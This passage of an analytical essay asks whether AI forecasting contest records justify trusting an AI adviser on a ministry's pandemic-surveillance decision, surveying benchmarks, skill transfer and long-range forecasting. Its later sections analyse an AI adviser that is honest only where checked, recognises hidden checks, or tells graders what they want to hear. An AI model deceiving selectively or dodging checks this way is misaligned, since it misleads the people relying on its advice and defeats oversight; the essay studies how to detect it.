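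It is harder to argue that Cassi's system only copied market prices. Its Brier score was 0.022 better than that of the due-date price (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040), whereas copying that price would give a lead of zero. The superforecasters' lead was 0.017 (interval 0.002 to 0.035). Neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests, but other people had singled out these two entries beforehand. The superforecasters saw market prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Cassi's system may likewise start from the price and improve on it, which would still be a skill, but a less useful one for questions without a market price.

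Good Judgment's best outside evidence is a Financial Times test on the US central bank's interest rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI system only matched the market and, according to its written reasons, relied heavily on market trackers. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by staying at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, being certain improved their Brier score by 0.006, but would have worsened it by 0.15 if there had been no cut. The central bank decides on rates only eight times a year, so it will take many years to tell good judgement from overconfidence this way.

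### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus avoids both the old baseline and the copying. It gives its paid professional forecasters, the Pros, some of the questions that AI systems are answering in the same season, and hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It then compares the median forecast of ten Pros with that of the ten best bots, which it picks by their scores on other questions. A score below zero means the bots did worse:

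| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring result covers 99 questions, and Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the gap between the bots and the Pros. This interval excludes gaps close to those of 2025, so it is better evidence of near-equality than a large p-value alone. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Good Judgment's July article still cited Metaculus as showing that the Pros lead "by a large margin", though neither 2026 season's results support that.

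The newest result, published on 1 December, is from the summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the Pros' lead was far too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

A ministry that buys a forecasting bot won't necessarily get one of the ten best. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots into one team, it scored −12.08, roughly what the best bots had scored two years earlier.

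### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting contest in which hundreds of people and bots compete individually. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to an Economist article republished in the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

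Luck can easily change who finishes ahead in a single season. If two forecasters differ by 0.02 in Brier score, like the two systems the official wanted to compare, the worse one would finish ahead about one time in six over fifty independent questions. The Cup uses a different score and may have more or fewer questions, so this estimate is rough.

Luck also matters more in a large field. If the twenty best entrants were equally good and five of them were AI systems, an AI system would win a quarter of the time. AI systems would take at least three of the top five places only about 7% of the time, which makes that result more impressive than the win. But if ten of the twenty were AI systems, they would take at least three of the top five places half the time.

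The people who enter are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Points depend on how long a forecast stays close to the truth, so the Cup favours entrants who can update every day, which is easier for a bot than for someone with a job. In his newsletter Telling the Future, Robert de Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches, though he accepts that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. He works with the forecasting company Preseen, so he might be expected to promote these results rather than play them down. The autumn Metaculus Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

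### Trading profits

Forecasting companies also cite their betting profits. The Hindustan Times article reports that FutureSearch's initial $100,000 portfolio on the betting site Kalshi had grown by 6% since June. It also reports that one of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* repeats the Preseen story and identifies the developer as co-founder Theo Summer.

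These are claims by companies with something to sell, and neither article lists the bets, which an outsider would need to check the claims. A real profit against other traders would be good evidence of skill, but a 6% gain can come from a few lucky bets. A trader can also profit by reacting to news faster than others, without predicting events further ahead.

The $1.94 million is about 55,000 times the original stake. Someone making only fair bets has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of a return that large, so if a million people tried, we would expect at most about 18 to succeed by luck alone. Far fewer people bet that way, and Summer may well be skilled, but people hear about a return like his because it is extreme.

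### Picking ventures

The closest test of business foresight is *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). The researchers took 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which would raise the most. They collected all predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while fundraising was still open, and deposited them in a public archive before the results came in.

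Each project was presented as an anonymous summary of about 500 words. Nineteen language models compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, and the researchers ranked the projects by their wins. A group of 346 managers also compared pairs of projects, making three comparisons each. Three investors with business school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, while being filmed and without using the internet.

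| Forecaster | Correlation with the true ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers together | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The paper's introduction puts the best investor at roughly 60% of pairs, not 67%. Several other models also scored above 0.60. Combining models, or combining models with people, did no better than Gemini on its own.

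Gemini's lead over the managers is clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is not (p = 0.063). The test covered only 30 projects, and Gemini was the best of nineteen models. The managers' figure doesn't describe any one manager, since each judged three pairs and the ranking combines hundreds of people's standards. Claude models ranked near the bottom among the models despite strong results on most common benchmarks, so general ability was a poor guide to which models would do well here.

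The task was also narrower than strategy, because it rewarded knowing what backers would pay for within a few weeks. Csaszar and colleagues discuss critics who argue that good strategy depends on new theories about what could work. Picking the most popular of 30 existing projects doesn't test the ability to form such theories. It also doesn't show whether a project was a good business, because a project can raise a lot of money and then fail to deliver.

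### What the questions have in common

Most of the questions in these records resolve within weeks or months, have exact wording, and concern events that will be publicly reported. In its spring season, Metaculus asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. On ForecastBench, half the market questions are priced within five points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd considers them nearly settled. All these contests also supply the questions, and Good Judgment notes that no benchmark measures skill at working out what to ask, which is a large part of what a ministry wants from an adviser.

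AI systems are well suited to public questions because they can read so much, though this helps only when someone has published relevant information. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans, and estimates that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour.

Of the official's dozen questions, the one most like those in the contests is whether at least 20 treatment plants will be sending weekly samples by 31 December 2027. It will have a clear answer, but not for more than a year, and it matters only if the ministry builds the network. The best evidence would probably come from the ministry's own files or from an engineer who knows which plants are short of staff.

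## Whether forecasting skill carries over to other subjects and longer horizons

The contests have tested AI systems mainly on public events a few weeks or months away, while the ministry wants advice on sewage, laboratories and pandemics, some of it for decades ahead. A good contest record helps only if the skill behind it lasts and carries over to other subjects and longer horizons. Researchers have good evidence that people who forecast well keep doing so on similar questions. They know less about whether the skill carries over to other subjects, and very little about whether it extends to long horizons.

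### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

Suppose that forecasters' accuracy on elections has a correlation of 0.3 with their accuracy on disease outbreaks, and that accuracy follows a bell curve in both subjects. A forecaster who is two standard deviations above average on elections is ahead of about 98% of the others. The best estimate of her position on outbreaks is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above average, which would put her ahead of about 73%. She still has a 26% chance of being below average on outbreaks.

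Some of this drop may come from luck in the scores. If luck accounts for half the variation in each score, a correlation of 0.6 between the underlying skills will appear as a correlation of 0.3 between the scores. Longer records would then show a stronger correlation. But if the skills themselves are only weakly related, the official will learn little about skill at forecasting outbreaks from election forecasts, however many there are.

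### Good forecasters stay good

The best-known evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that competed in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 of the project's volunteers, who forecast up to 199 events over two years. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first three months of 2012. The researchers compared people's scores within each question, so nobody gained by choosing easy questions.

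After 25 questions had closed, researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far. These forecasters had attempted an average of only about 15 questions, but the two groups stayed 0.54 standard deviations apart in accuracy over the rest of the two-year study.

Mellers and colleagues also report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.88, which measures how consistently the same people do well across questions, with 1 being perfect. Alpha depends heavily on the number of questions. If 0.88 describes a record of all 199, two separate records of a dozen questions each, about as many as the sewage memo yielded, would have a correlation of only about 0.31. Somebody who scored two standard deviations above average on one dozen would then be likely to score only about 0.6 above on the next, even if the subject stayed the same.

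*The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) reports that people's past accuracy is the best predictor of their future accuracy. In a US government tournament in 2018, tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge, together with age, sex and education, explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. A model that also included their results and activity on 80 earlier questions explained up to 57%. When fewer than 40 questions had resolved, however, the best single predictor was how many forecasts a person had made, rather than how accurate those forecasts had been.

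Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the usual way to find top forecasters, which is to ask a large group 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months and keep the best 2%. They point out that this doesn't work when the questions take many years to resolve.

### From one subject to another

Mellers and colleagues sorted their questions by region, by format and by how long they stayed open, then checked whether the same people did well in each group. All the correlations were positive. For example, people who forecast well on questions about China also tended to do well on questions about Latin America. A single underlying factor accounted for much of the variation.

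That is encouraging, but every question was about world politics or economics. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average and 418 at most. The study therefore can't show whether the same people would have been good at forecasting laboratory times or the behaviour of a new virus.

The researchers also found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.23 with scores on a test of pattern recognition and about 0.2 with political knowledge. It correlated more strongly, at 0.30, with working in a team. A forecaster who moves to a new subject keeps her intelligence but may lose a good team.

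Tetlock's earlier study of 284 experts, the basis of *Expert Political Judgment*, found that subject knowledge mattered less than one might expect. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues summarise its main results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Experts forecasting in their own fields struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on changes of leader, policy and economic growth. The researchers also point out that critics exaggerate how badly the experts did when they say the study found them no better than chance.

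This result could mean that the experts had a general skill that worked almost as well outside their own fields. It could also mean that the events were so hard to predict that knowing more about them hardly helped, in which case there was little skill to carry over.

### Why AI systems may differ from people

Forecasting skill can correlate across subjects in people because some people are more patient or open-minded than others and bring those habits to every subject. AI systems differ in their training data, search tools and instructions, any of which could help in one subject and not another. A system with access to a good archive of medical news might forecast outbreaks better than other systems but elections worse.

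Some signs of skill in people are much weaker evidence of skill in an AI. For example, a volunteer who keeps updating her forecasts shows that she cares about getting them right, but a bot may do so every hour only because someone scheduled it to.

A developer can train a system on thousands of resolved contest questions. The system's forecasting score may then partly reflect practice with that type of question, and that practice may not help it much in writing a ten-page memo.

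Forecasting skill in different subjects could be more strongly correlated among AI systems than among people, because newer models tend to improve at many things at once. A comparison that included five years of models would then show a strong correlation. But the ministry is choosing among this year's models, and the correlation among those could be weak, as the Kickstarter test suggested.

In the FABench backtest, Wang and colleagues found that the models' accuracy varied widely by subject. With search, their average results correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.14 on health, 0.25 on weather and 0.26 on culture. On weather and culture, they did no better than someone who always says 50%. Those questions may have been harder for everybody, so the scores don't prove that the models were less skilled in those subjects. The smallest subject also had only 13 questions.

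Comparing one model with itself on the same questions is more informative. Kimi K3 gained more from full search than any other model, but on geopolitics it made the model's forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that news about geopolitics before an event is mostly commentary and competing predictions, whereas a company or regulator may have already published the decisive fact about a drug approval. A system could therefore earn a good record on health questions by finding such facts, but do badly on subjects where nobody has published any.

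The official could check this by calculating a system's lead over a simple baseline separately for each subject. If the lead is similar for elections, prices and film openings, she has some reason to expect a lead on outbreaks. If it comes almost entirely from one subject, the overall score will be a misleading guide to the others.

### Why old long-range forecasts are hard to learn from

The simplest way to study long-range forecasting would be to look up what people predicted decades ago. Open Philanthropy tried this, but found many of the old forecasts vague or hard to check, and learned little even from the clear ones.

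For example, one forecast from 1980 was that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. This is precise enough to grade, but it amounts to growth of about 1.8% a year, roughly the rate at which the population was already growing, so anyone could have produced it by extending the trend. Most old studies include no baseline of this kind for comparison, and few of their forecasters stated probabilities.

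The forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever checked the results. When one method seemed to work better than another, the studies were rarely designed to show why. Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study of old forecasts, with a target of at least 400, and found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

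Tetlock's data avoided most of these problems, but most of the "long-term" forecasts in his 2005 book covered only three to five years. His experts had also made some 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022.

### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of experts how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers and compared specialists in each subject with other well-educated professionals, whom they call generalists. In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues measured how well each group distinguished events that happened from those that didn't at each horizon.

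The last two columns below give the chance that a random case where the event happened had a higher forecast than a random case where it didn't. Guessing would give 50%.

| Subject | Forecasters | Brier score, all horizons | Right order, 5 years | Right order, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 98% | 97% |
| Nuclear weapons | Generalists | 0.057 | 93% | 89% |
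| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | about 86% | about 75% |
| Borders | Generalists | 0.092 | about 86% | about 75% |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists forecast more accurately than the generalists five years ahead, and their accuracy barely fell at 25 years. They also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On borders, specialist knowledge gave no advantage at any horizon, and errors grew over time about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

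The nuclear result rests on very few events. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, and no other country on the list became a declared nuclear power. On average, the specialists had given these three a 71% to 75% chance over 25 years, and the generalists 51% to 54%. Pakistan tested soon after India did, so the two tests are hardly independent. Only four specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997. The main statistical test also treats a country's 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts as separate cases, although one nuclear test can settle all three, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

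Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance. To test how much the result depended on Iran not having built a bomb, they rescored the forecasts as if it had, and the specialists' lead grew slightly.

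In the follow-up, Tetlock and colleagues favour Daniel Treisman's explanation for why expertise would last for 25 years in forecasting nuclear proliferation but be useless in forecasting border changes. Treisman, who had commented on the original study, suggests that specialists know what to look for when a country might build a bomb, because it needs certain technology, money and political motives, while borders change for too many different local reasons. He argues more generally that expertise should help most when a process is regular enough to learn but not so regular that everybody already understands it.

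If he is right, the ministry should expect a specialist's advantage to last longer on some parts of the memo than on others. It should last longer on the time needed to set up a sequencing laboratory, which depends on steps that engineers know well. Predicting where the next dangerous virus will come from may be more like predicting borders, so the advantage there may fade sooner.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

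None of this shows whether the people with the best short-run records deserve the most trust about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out with a tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The rules rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

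In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put 172 questions to superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The questions ranged from events a year or two away to the risk of human extinction by 2100. The researchers report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of argument hardly changed either group's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when the dates were too distant for them to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast.

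*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the groups on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public.

That sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

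The overall tie between superforecasters and specialists hides a pattern in their mistakes:

| Question | Superforecasters | Specialists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% | 8.6% | Yes |
| Probability given to the result AI achieved on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Achieved |
| Cost in 2024 of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
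| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, in million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

In both subjects, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. An adviser who generally expects new technology to arrive quickly could therefore look very good or very bad, depending on which subject the test covered more.

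### Why a zero correlation doesn't settle who is right

The institute then compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the most accurate participants were about as worried about the long run as the others.

The institute compared people's short-run accuracy with the size of their risk estimates. It couldn't compare that accuracy with their long-run accuracy, which nobody will know for decades, so we can't conclude that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions.

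Suppose the true risk of some catastrophe is 5%. Four forecasters who were accurate on short-run questions all estimate 5%. Of four who were inaccurate, two estimate 1% and two estimate 9%. Both groups average 5%, so short-run accuracy has no correlation with the estimates, even though the forecasters who did well on short-run questions are also the ones who are right about the long run. With the same estimates, the correlation would still be zero if the true risk were 1% and short-run skill didn't carry over at all.

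The test could also have missed a weak correlation. If the tournament's questions measured skill about as well as those in the Good Judgment Project, a true correlation of 0.15 would show up as about 0.11 after 38 questions. Even if all 169 people had answered every question, the margin of error would be about ±0.15, too wide to distinguish 0.11 from zero.

A clear correlation could have misled people too. In 1997 Tetlock also asked about nuclear war. The nuclear specialists put the chance of one within 25 years at 11%, and the generalists put it at 18%. No war came, so the specialists had the better average Brier score across the 10- and 25-year forecasts, 0.01 against 0.06. Had a war broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. The specialists' better record therefore depends on a single outcome, which could have been different even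 if their probabilities were right.

In 1997, both groups put the probability of nuclear war at about 30% over the next 50 years and about 40% over the next 100. So even someone who completely trusted the specialists' record could not have used it to choose between the two groups' long-run estimates.

The official has much the same problem with the tournament. If one superforecaster puts the risk of some catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%, their scores on the 38 questions give her no good reason to choose between them. When more questions resolve in 2030, the institute will be able to check whether people who were accurate over two or three years were also accurate over eight, though 2030 is still far from 2100.

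### How far ahead AI systems can see

Astral Codex Ten calls the study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot" in research on long horizons, and notes that it is evidence only about people. No comparable study of AI systems exists. Models trained on old text may eventually make one possible, but the current ones are too weak.

There is a little evidence from shorter periods. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which AI forecasters beat a prediction market only shortly after it opened, when the outcome was furthest away. New markets usually have few informed traders, so this result may mean that they are easier to beat rather than that AI systems are relatively good at longer horizons.

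### Repeated mistakes about AI progress

According to Astral Codex Ten, top human forecasters have underestimated AI every year since the 2022 tournament, and so have AI systems that match them on other subjects. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. The article counts this forecast among the failures.

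Some of the experts interviewed for the article doubt that anything is wrong with the forecasters. AI abilities tend to improve together, so a few years of unexpectedly fast progress will make dozens of forecasts fail at once. On this view, forecasters made a single mistake about 2022 to 2026, and later forecasts could well overestimate progress.

Superforecasters in the tournament gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000, which would be hard to put down to bad luck. If all four depended entirely on one cause, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That is still a bad miss, but good forecasters who make many predictions will have a few like it.

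Others think the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it a little for present circumstances, and they beat people who reason from one big idea. With AI, the people who reasoned from the idea that performance improves predictably as developers use more computing power and data may have done better.

I find the second explanation somewhat more convincing because forecasters had several years to learn from their earlier errors before the 5% forecast. But one unusually fast trend that lasted until 2026 would produce the same pattern. Big ideas about AI have also led people to expect too much, as the AI Futures Project did for 2025.

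One of the tournament's questions for 2030 may help to tell the explanations apart. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

It is hard to correct an AI forecaster for this bias. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that instructing a system to assume AI will advance quickly doesn't work, because the system raises its numbers on every question about AI without properly working out what fast progress would imply.

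A similar problem could affect the sewage memo. Contests about elections, prices and interest rates mostly reward forecasters who start from how often things have happened before. The memo's central dispute is whether forty years of pandemics are a fair guide to the next one. If a system earned its record by relying on past frequencies, the official can't tell from that record whether the system can recognise when they are misleading.

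## Whether a good record shows honesty on the questions that matter most

Even if the system's forecasting skill carries over to pandemics, the official would know only that it can work out good answers, not whether it will give them to her. A forecast earns a good score only when the system both believes what is true (competence) and says what it believes (honesty), so a track record measures the two together.

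Anthropic has tested honesty separately, using scenarios from the MASK benchmark. The tester asks a model a question in a neutral setting and treats the answer as its belief, then puts the model under pressure and looks for a contradiction. In one scenario, the model manages a family's public image, and someone asks whether a court convicted a family member. A model fails if it changes its answer and insists on the new one, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone.

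The official could run the same test by asking the system about sequencing times in a fresh conversation, then again while it is defending its memo. This would catch an adviser whose answers shift, but not one that gives the same false answer both times.

### A thousand accurate forecasts

An adviser might also be honest only where somebody will check. The argument that a track record can't expose such an adviser has four steps:

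1. An adviser that wants trust has a reason to be accurate wherever somebody will check, whatever it plans to do with the trust.
2. It can tell which questions somebody will check, and it is good enough to answer them accurately.
3. An honest adviser and a selectively dishonest one, which lies only where nobody will check, therefore give the same answers to the checked questions.
4. The track record contains only those answers, so it can't show which kind of adviser the client has.

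Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system is selectively dishonest and a 90% chance that it is honest. She then sees a thousand accurate forecasts. An honest system and a selectively dishonest one were equally likely to produce them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of dishonesty stays at 10%, no matter how many more such forecasts she sees.

The record does protect her against advisers that lie less selectively. An adviser that lied at random, with a 1% chance on each checked question, would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of answering a thousand of them without lying.

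The selectively dishonest adviser knows the answers, unlike the ignorant forecasters who can pass calibration tests. A very good record is even slightly worrying, because an adviser that predicts events well can probably also predict which of its claims people will check. I think the argument is valid, so anyone who wants to avoid its conclusion has to show that one of the first two premises is false or find evidence outside the record.

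### When a lie is worth the trust it costs

Economists have studied this problem in human advisers for decades. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a client who doesn't know whether an adviser is a friend or an enemy and can judge only by what the adviser does. An enemy gains by giving accurate and valuable information for a while, because this builds a reputation he can later exploit. When some decisions matter more than others, he can tell the truth about small ones and wait to lie about a large one.

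A simplified example shows when a supplier would remain truthful. Suppose the system's supplier earns $1 million a year from the ministry and expects ten more years of fees. It also owns part of a company that makes sequencing machines. If the ministry catches the supplier in a lie, the supplier loses the remaining $10 million in fees.

| Advice | Gain from lying | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
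|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which clinic should get a new freezer | $0.2 million | 90% | $9 million | No |
| Whether the network will be cheap to run | $20 million | 90% | $9 million | Yes |
| Whether to average pandemic losses over forty years | $0.2 million | 1% | $0.1 million | Yes |

The supplier is honest about the freezer because its future fees are worth far more than it would gain by lying. It lies about running costs, although the ministry will probably find out, because the gain exceeds all the fees it could lose. On the averaging question, even a small gain is enough to make it lie because it is so unlikely to be caught. The incentive to lie could be strongest on the memo's central claim, if a lie there would bring a large gain with a tiny chance of exposure.

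Sobel uses the same logic to explain why people form long-term arrangements without binding contracts. An adviser with ten years of fees ahead has a lot to lose if caught lying. With one year left, getting caught costs the adviser at most $1 million, so a lie worth $3 million becomes profitable.

Under the theory, a good record also has some value, because some dishonest advisers lie even where somebody will check. Suppose the official's 10% is split evenly between a system that lies on one checked question in twenty and a system that never lies where somebody will check. After sixty checked answers without a lie, the chance that it is the first kind falls from 5% to about 0.2%. The chance that it is the second kind, which is the greater danger in a large decision, rises slightly to 5.3%.

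Better record-keeping might not help either. Best and Quigley (2017) point out that improved records make persuaders more credible, but don't obviously make them more honest.

*Deception, Exploitation and Lifespan of Buyer-Seller Relationship in Experience Goods Markets* (Özyurt, 2017) studies an expert who can recommend treatments his customers don't need. If they know he is an opportunist, he can get his best outcome by always being honest. If they think he may be honest on principle, he can build a reputation for honesty and then exploit later customers. Each customer buys only once, so the model fits a company with thousands of small clients better than it fits a ministry.

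A client could limit the damage by starting with small decisions. In the model in *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020), the stakes rise over time when the possible conflict of interest is large. But the client in that model knows how far the two sides' interests conflict, whereas the official is trying to find out. If she starts small, an impatient liar will do little harm before she catches it, but a patient one can wait until the pandemic decision to lie.

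Even a friendly adviser may misstate its views to protect its reputation. If officials suspect AI systems of favouring surveillance, a system that wants them to keep listening might recommend the stockpile even when it believes the surveillance network is better.

The dollar figures apply better to a supplier than to the AI system itself. Training could have led the system to pursue something its supplier never intended, and nobody could put a dollar value on that.

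### Checks the adviser can't see coming

The argument is weaker if the adviser can't tell which questions somebody will check. The official could ask why infections fell at a clinic last year without mentioning that she has a confidential audit with the answer. This may look to the system like another question that nobody will check.

Suppose she hides 20 such checks among her ordinary questions, and each has a 15% chance of exposing a selectively dishonest system. The chance that it gets through all 20 is 0.85²⁰, or about 3.9%. If an honest system always passes, a clean result lowers her 10% to

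0.1 × 0.039 / (0.1 × 0.039 + 0.9) ≈ 0.4%.

That is far more than a thousand ordinary forecasts achieved, but it depends on some generous assumptions:

| What is true of the 20 checks | Chance of dishonesty after a clean result |
|---|---|
| They are independent, and an honest system always passes | 0.4% |
| An honest system fails 5% of them by mistake | 1.2% |
| There is a 20% chance that a dishonest system recognises them all | 2.5% |
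| They share one blind spot, so they all succeed or fail together | 8.6% |
| A dishonest system certainly recognises them all | 10% |

If there is a 20% chance that a dishonest system recognises every check, no number of checks can bring the figure below about 2.2%. An honest system that fails 5% of checks by mistake has a 64% chance of failing at least one of the 20, so the official shouldn't dismiss an adviser over a single failure.

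Hidden checks also deter lies, but only those worth less to the supplier than the expected penalty. If the supplier has a 5% chance of losing $10 million, a lie worth more than $0.5 million is still profitable.

The larger problem is that some questions can't be hidden checks. The official might have a secret audit of a clinic, but not a secret record of the next century's pandemics, and a capable system can infer that. It could answer honestly whenever a question might be a check and still lie about averaging.

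For those questions, she can compare advisers built by different people. Forethought suggests that groups with different political affiliations could each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the systems tend to converge. Suppose each of two systems has a 10% chance of lying about averaging. If they lie independently, both will lie only 1% of the time, and their agreement would mislead her only if they told the same lie. If one system lies 60% of the time when the other does, both will lie 6% of the time.

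The second figure may be closer to the truth for systems that learned from similar text under similar graders. Comparing these systems should work best for detecting a motive that only one supplier has, such as owning shares in a sequencing company. It works less well for detecting a fault that their usual training produces in all of them.

### Telling people what they want to hear

One such fault can arise without the system planning it. Graders can reward accuracy only on questions whose answers they can check, so a system may learn in training to be accurate on those questions and to please the graders on the rest. Its track record will again look like an honest system's.

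The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes this failure in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). He thinks a model could learn to tell people what they want to hear without complex long-term planning or an understanding of how its training works, so he expects simple forms of this to appear much earlier than strategic deception. The overselling that Greenblatt saw on hard-to-check tasks is consistent with his account.

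A system that merely pleases people is easier to catch because it doesn't try to detect tests. The official could ask it the same question in two fresh conversations, mentioning in one that the minister likes the sewage network and in the other that he likes the stockpile. If the recommendation changes to match the minister's preference, she has found the fault without knowing which project is better.

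Forethought proposes that independent evaluators publish similar measurements. They could report how often a system gives different audiences contradictory answers. They could also ask pairs of questions that differ only in whether they touch the developer's commercial interests, and check whether the system becomes more evasive or changes its sources when they do. Forethought also suggests testing whether people answer questions about a subject better or worse after discussing related topics with the system. This could reveal an adviser that misleads people without saying anything false.

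These tests can miss a preference that all graders share. If graders of every political persuasion like bold arguments about neglected catastrophes, the system may give such an argument to both ministers.

### Does honesty on checkable questions extend to others?

Christiano's main proposal was to find out by experiment. He imagined a language model that has learned French and English from ordinary text. People using dictionaries and textbooks train it to answer questions about French grammar and word meanings. They don't train it to give correct answers about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict the next word, so it must have some information about tone. Bilingual speakers then judge whether its answers reflect that information.

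He suggested comparing a model trained on a category of questions with one that wasn't, so that a hard subject wouldn't be mistaken for dishonesty. He also wanted only three to five categories, because the real problem involves only a few big jumps. People can answer some questions quickly and others with careful thought. Careful people make mistakes on a third group that a very thorough analysis would catch, and they never find the right answers to the last group.

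Only the first two of the three jumps between these groups can be tested. If the AI stays honest through both, Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of another success after a short run of successes, gives a 75% chance that it will stay honest through the third. That is hardly enough for the ministry's largest decision, and the rule assumes that the third jump is similar to the first two.

Christiano guessed that training on two categories wouldn't be enough to make the model honest about the third. He thought the training was much more likely to work if people also rewarded plausible answers about tone and penalised inconsistent ones. He put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%.

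A critic in the discussion of *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%. The critic argued that training for plausibility produces plausible answers, not necessarily correct ones. A fully honest model would pass the checks, but so would a coherent model that is often wrong. Christiano replied that each added check rules out more ways of answering badly, and that the question eventually becomes whether telling the truth is the easiest remaining way to pass.

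He also thought honesty was more likely to carry over for reports than for decisions, because there is one intended way to translate what a model knows into English but no single intended way to decide. On that view, the ministry has more reason to hope for honest reports about sequencing than for sound recommendations.

Later experiments have tested parts of this. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, researchers trained models on questions such as whether a text's author was male or female. Some models learned from examples with true final answers and others from examples with false ones. In one false example, the reasoning slightly favoured a female author, but the final answer was "male". They then tested the models on unrelated material, including sycophancy, false premises and 90 questions about subjects that China censors.

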